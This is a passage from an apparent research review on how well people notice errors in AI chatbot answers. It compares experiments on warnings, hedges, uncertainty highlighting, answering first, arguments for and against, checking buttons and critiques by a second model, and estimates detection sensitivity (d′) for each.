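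People don't always use what they know about a system's behavior, even when it could help them judge its answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants rated genuine answers as more accurate than hallucinated ones, so they could partly tell them apart. But they rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused about the same as those of a system that never did, even though a model that declines to guess deserves more trust when it does answer.

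People also judge a whole system by one answer. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research on this habit, which works fairly well with humans. For example, a friend who is fussy about grammar can probably also write a good sentence. But Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that language models could solve hard problems and still fail easy ones, so the inference is riskier with them.

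Learning about an error can lower readers' trust in an AI system without making its next answer look less believable. In the BBC focus groups, 36 people looked at real AI news summaries that contained errors. Many who learned about a factual error said they would check more in future. But when a later summary looked clean and cited familiar outlets, some went back to skimming.

Users' opinion of a system also depends on which of its answers they can judge. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper on poetry and environmental change. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not measured memory, but Illingworth knew this only because he had co-written the paper.

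Suppose a researcher gets 100 answers from a chatbot, 20 of them in her own field, and the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time in every subject. She catches 80% of the errors in her field and 10% of the others, so on average she notices 1.6 errors in her field and 0.8 outside it. If she divides these 2.4 errors by all 100 answers, the chatbot seems to be wrong 2.4% of the time. If she counts only the errors and answers in her field, she gets 8%, much closer to the actual 10%. The second estimate can still mislead her if the chatbot is better or worse in her field than elsewhere, and specialists tend to ask harder questions about their own subject.

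## What makes errors easier to notice

A good remedy for fluent, plausible errors would raise readers' sensitivity (d′), so that they reject more wrong statements without rejecting more correct ones. Hard-to-read fonts don't seem to do this, because they also led to mistakes on undistorted questions. The d′ values below are rough because they are calculated from published averages.

### General warnings

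Nahar and colleagues tested the kind of general warning that many chatbots carry. Of their 419 participants, 212 saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer, and 207 saw no warning. Each participant rated 18 answers, of which six were correct, six had minor errors and six had major errors.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
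| Minor errors rated as inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Major errors rated as inaccurate | 48% | 57% |
| Average accuracy rating of correct answers (1–5) | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning helped people notice errors without lowering their belief in correct answers. Assuming people rejected about 9% of correct answers with or without the warning, d′, a measure of how well they told false answers from correct ones, rose from 0.7 to 0.9 for minor errors and from 1.3 to 1.5 for major ones. The gain was modest, and readers still failed to flag more than two-thirds of the minor errors. With the warning, they disliked more of the false answers but were about as willing to like or share them.

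A general warning doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so readers must have found clues in the answers themselves. Some planted errors had such clues. In one answer with a minor error, the sun "surprisingly" looked pale violet from space. In the version with a major error, it was neon green and space agencies were keeping this secret. A warning may encourage readers to take such oddities seriously, but it can do little to help them notice a wrong birthday in an ordinary sentence.

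In the first experiment of a 2026 paper on sunscreen, 508 adults in Germany imagined that a friend wanted advice on buying sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read a conversation with a fictional chatbot. Some first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was below the threshold set in advance for a meaningful difference.

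The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Everything ChatAI said in the sunscreen experiment was correct, so the experiment could only test whether the disclaimer made people doubt correct information, not whether it helped them find errors. The disclaimer caused little such doubt, and Nahar and colleagues found the same.

The disclaimer was also easier to overlook because it appeared once, before the conversation, while Nahar and colleagues' warning appeared with all 18 answers. In the sunscreen experiment, 55% of participants failed a check on whether they had been told about ChatAI's data sources, although excluding those participants didn't change the results.

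People may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer, though neither experiment lasted long enough to test this. Warnings can also make people doubt correct information. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which warnings about misinformation reduced trust in genuine news, and Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found in *Echoes of Doubt* that people believed news less after reading about generative AI.

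### Hedges as reminders to check

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges reduce reliance on wrong medical answers. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions. For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…").

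| What people saw | Answered correctly when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 0.8 |
| First-person hedges on half | 90.2% | 47.8% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 88.7% | 40.1% | 1.0 |
| No AI (same questions) | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |

First-person hedges helped people reject wrong answers without leading them to reject more correct ones. Overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%, a statistically significant gain. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain that was not significant. People who had no AI did about as well (74.2%) as those who saw first-person hedges, partly because the AI was wrong so often.

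The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. But unlike the players in the trivia game with Marvin, these participants could check other sources, and the hedges seem to have prompted them to do so. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

The reminder seems to have affected unhedged answers too. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. Within the first-person group, d′ was about 1.3 for both hedged and unhedged answers. A few hedges may therefore have made people check answers more in general, while each hedge mainly made them more willing to disagree. This breakdown is exploratory and has wide margins of error,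 so it is only suggestive.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. The average intention to use it was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants to keep its users might therefore prefer impersonal hedges, although they seem to help users less.

Steyvers and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that hedges could help more if they also tracked the model's uncertainty. The best strength for a hedge is less clear. In an experiment in which 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with an AI assistant, moderate expressions of uncertainty led to better performance, more trust and more satisfaction than strong or weak ones, whether or not the assistant was accurate.

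### Highlighting doubtful passages

Unlike a general warning, highlighting can show readers where to look. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) tested this by asking people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, with 90 participants, an AI search tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Of those who used the tool, 47% answered that question correctly, compared with 93% of those who used an ordinary search engine. Yet the two groups rated their tools as about equally reliable.

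In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the question the tool tended to get wrong, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 53% with red highlighting and 58% with both colours. Accuracy on the two routine questions was high in all three groups, so there was no sign that highlighting made people reject correct answers. People who saw highlighting rated the tool as slightly less reliable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

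These were nearly ideal conditions for highlighting. The researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for everything except the first search on the difficult question, so the red numbers mostly marked real errors, and a second search would usually correct them. Among people who asked for the whole comparison in their first search, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

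Highlighting can also make the rest of a text look safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for estimating a model's uncertainty about each part of its answer, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. Methods that compare several answers from the same model are weakest when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose a text contains ten errors and a careful reader would catch three without help. If highlighting marks six of the errors and the reader checks each mark successfully, the reader catches six. But if the model assigns high confidence to most of its mistakes and highlighting marks only two, a reader who checks only those will catch at most two, fewer than without highlighting.

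A tool could instead start with the reader's own doubts. *U-Lens* (2026) asked people to mark passages in long AI answers that seemed uncertain and to say what information would help them. Such a tool could help readers resolve their doubts, but fluent, plausible errors often don't raise any.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and a withheld answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

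One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth group saw the reasoning but had to work out the recommended answer themselves. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Type of advice | Switched to the advice when it was right | Kept from switching when it was wrong | d′ |
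|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.3 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.7 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 0.4 |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 63% | 0.5 |

All three remedies made people less likely to follow wrong advice. People who saw highlighting or had to work out the answer also seemed to follow correct advice less often, but these drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice.

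This result is encouraging for disclaimers, but it may be due to chance. It was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons on the combined measure, and it didn't carry over to the jars. If moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as following it, d′ for the jars was about 0.6 both with and without the disclaimer.

Highlighting probably did less here than in the car experiment for two reasons. A low probability is weaker evidence of an error for a word than for a car's measurement, because it may mean only that the sentence could have been phrased differently. Participants also weren't supposed to use outside sources to check what the highlighting had made them doubt.

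The disclaimer added little time, but highlighting and withholding the answer both slowed people down significantly. On the jar questions, withholding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. Each of the three remedies made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate and left people less confident.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

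Asking people to commit to their own answer first is meant to make them think before the AI's answer influences them. Bo and colleagues had everyone do this, partly because they expected people to rely too readily on advice shown alongside the question. Their experiment therefore can't show how much answering first helps, but it does show that it isn't enough on its own. People who got plain advice on the logic questions still switched to the wrong advice 56% of the time. Across all groups, final accuracy was 46%, but it would have been 62% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

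The closest comparison is a small one among doctors in Xu and colleagues' skin disease study. The doctors deferred to the AI less often if they gave their own diagnosis first.

Writing down an answer before reading the AI's could be particularly useful against semantic illusions. Someone who has just written that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin might notice when a chatbot names Louis Pasteur. Having the right fact fresh in mind barely helped in the Moses experiments, but a written answer gives the reader a name to compare with the chatbot's. Researchers could test this by having some people answer a question before they read an AI-written paragraph about it.

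When people don't know the subject, their first answer is a guess, so if the AI's answer differs, they have little basis for telling which is wrong. Kim and colleagues didn't ask for first answers in their medical experiment because they didn't expect participants to know the answers. People may also hold on to a wrong first answer. On the logic questions, Bo and colleagues' participants who were given plain advice ignored it 34% of the time when it was correct.

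Answering first also takes time. On the logic questions, people spent longer on their first attempt than on reading the advice and answering again, though the first attempt included reading the question, which they would have had to do anyway. Few people who use a chatbot to save effort will want to solve the problem themselves first.

### Arguments for and against a claim

Another way to stop people from accepting an AI's answer without question is to show them arguments for and against a claim. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true or false. Half of the claims were false, and their writers had designed them to fool readers. One group saw only the claim. The other four groups also saw either ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, passages from Wikipedia,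 or the passages with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation.

| What people saw | Judged correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Judged correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Showing people arguments on both sides helped them when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong but hurt them when it was right. It made them less likely to agree with ChatGPT but hardly improved their ability to tell when it was wrong. d′, a measure of that ability, was between 0.7 and 0.8 both for arguments on both sides and for the verdict with an explanation, if a judgement against ChatGPT's verdict counts as rejecting it.

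At these rates, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the model was wrong more than 40% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims, so showing both sides lowered overall accuracy by about six percentage points compared with showing its verdict and explanation.

Errors can be hard to notice partly because a model can argue well for a false claim. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he ranked third when arguing for it. A reader who didn't know baseball had two equally fluent paragraphs and no way to choose between them. In 42% of the explanations for their judgements, people said they had compared the strength of the two arguments.

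Sometimes the arguments revealed the answer. In about 27% of the explanations, people said that both sides had led to the same conclusion, because ChatGPT couldn't find a case for one side or conceded the point while arguing for it. This clue might be more common if the model declined to argue for a side that lacked evidence.

### Buttons for checking an answer

A chatbot can also offer to check its own answer against evidence. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify*, as part of the same experiment in which people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

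The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions. The first had no checking tool, and the second had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The third had an optional button for checking the answer, and the fourth required people to click the button before continuing. McVerry reports that only people who clicked became more sceptical, and that the icon alone wasn't enough. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked.

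People who chose to click may already have been more doubtful, so comparing them with people who didn't click can't show how much the button helped. A fairer test would compare everyone who had the optional button, including those who ignored it, with everyone who had no tool. The compulsory-click version also avoids this problem, because everyone in it had to click.

The experiment was also limited because the assistant's answers were always false. A button that made people distrust everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them find errors. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to offer the same button with correct answers and see whether belief in those answers held steady or rose.

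### Critiques by a second model

A developer can have a second model look for errors instead of leaving the check to the user. People then have to judge two AI-written texts, and the second can also be fluent, plausible and wrong. Si and colleagues' experiment, in which ChatGPT checked claims written by other people, gives some idea of the result. ChatGPT's verdicts and explanations raised people's accuracy from 59% to 74%. Wikipedia passages raised it to 73%, but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with ChatGPT.

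People also follow the checker when it is wrong, and then do worse than they would with no help. Adding the passages to ChatGPT's explanation didn't significantly reduce this problem, though people took 2.7 minutes per claim. When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, which better models' explanations may do less often.

If people respond to right and wrong verdicts as they did in this experiment, a model's check leads to better judgements than the passages do as long as the model is wrong less than about 30% of the time. ChatGPT's error rate in 2023 was just below that. A current model that was wrong on 5% of such claims would have a clear advantage over the passages, unless its remaining errors were much more convincing.

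Models can now find many errors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested a model instructed to mark hallucinated passages, and its marks overlapped with 75% of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as hallucinated. Another model examined the misses and attributed 64% of them to mistakes in the human labels. Leaving those out would raise the hit rate to about 89%. That figure may be too high, because the second model checked only the misses, and some of the labels the first model agreed with may also have been wrong.

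False alarms become a bigger problem as errors become rarer. Park and colleagues found that a model with a list of error types caught 79% of errors but also flagged 20% of correct statements. If it reviewed 100 statements, five of them wrong, it would flag about four of the errors and 19 correct statements, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. Checking 23 statements is still much faster than checking 100, but a user who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to ignore the flags. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the model would flag only about two correct statements along with the four errors.

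Lists of error types may help people as well as models. One such list seemed to help the scholars in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* find false citation details. Before they had it, one scholar noticed such an error only because the answer got that scholar's own name wrong. But the scholars had already evaluated answers without the list, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

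Relying on an AI critic could also weaken people's own ability to find errors. In one experiment on detecting misinformation, AI help improved people's performance by an average of 21%. But when they judged new items without help in the fourth week, they did 15.3% worse than at the start.
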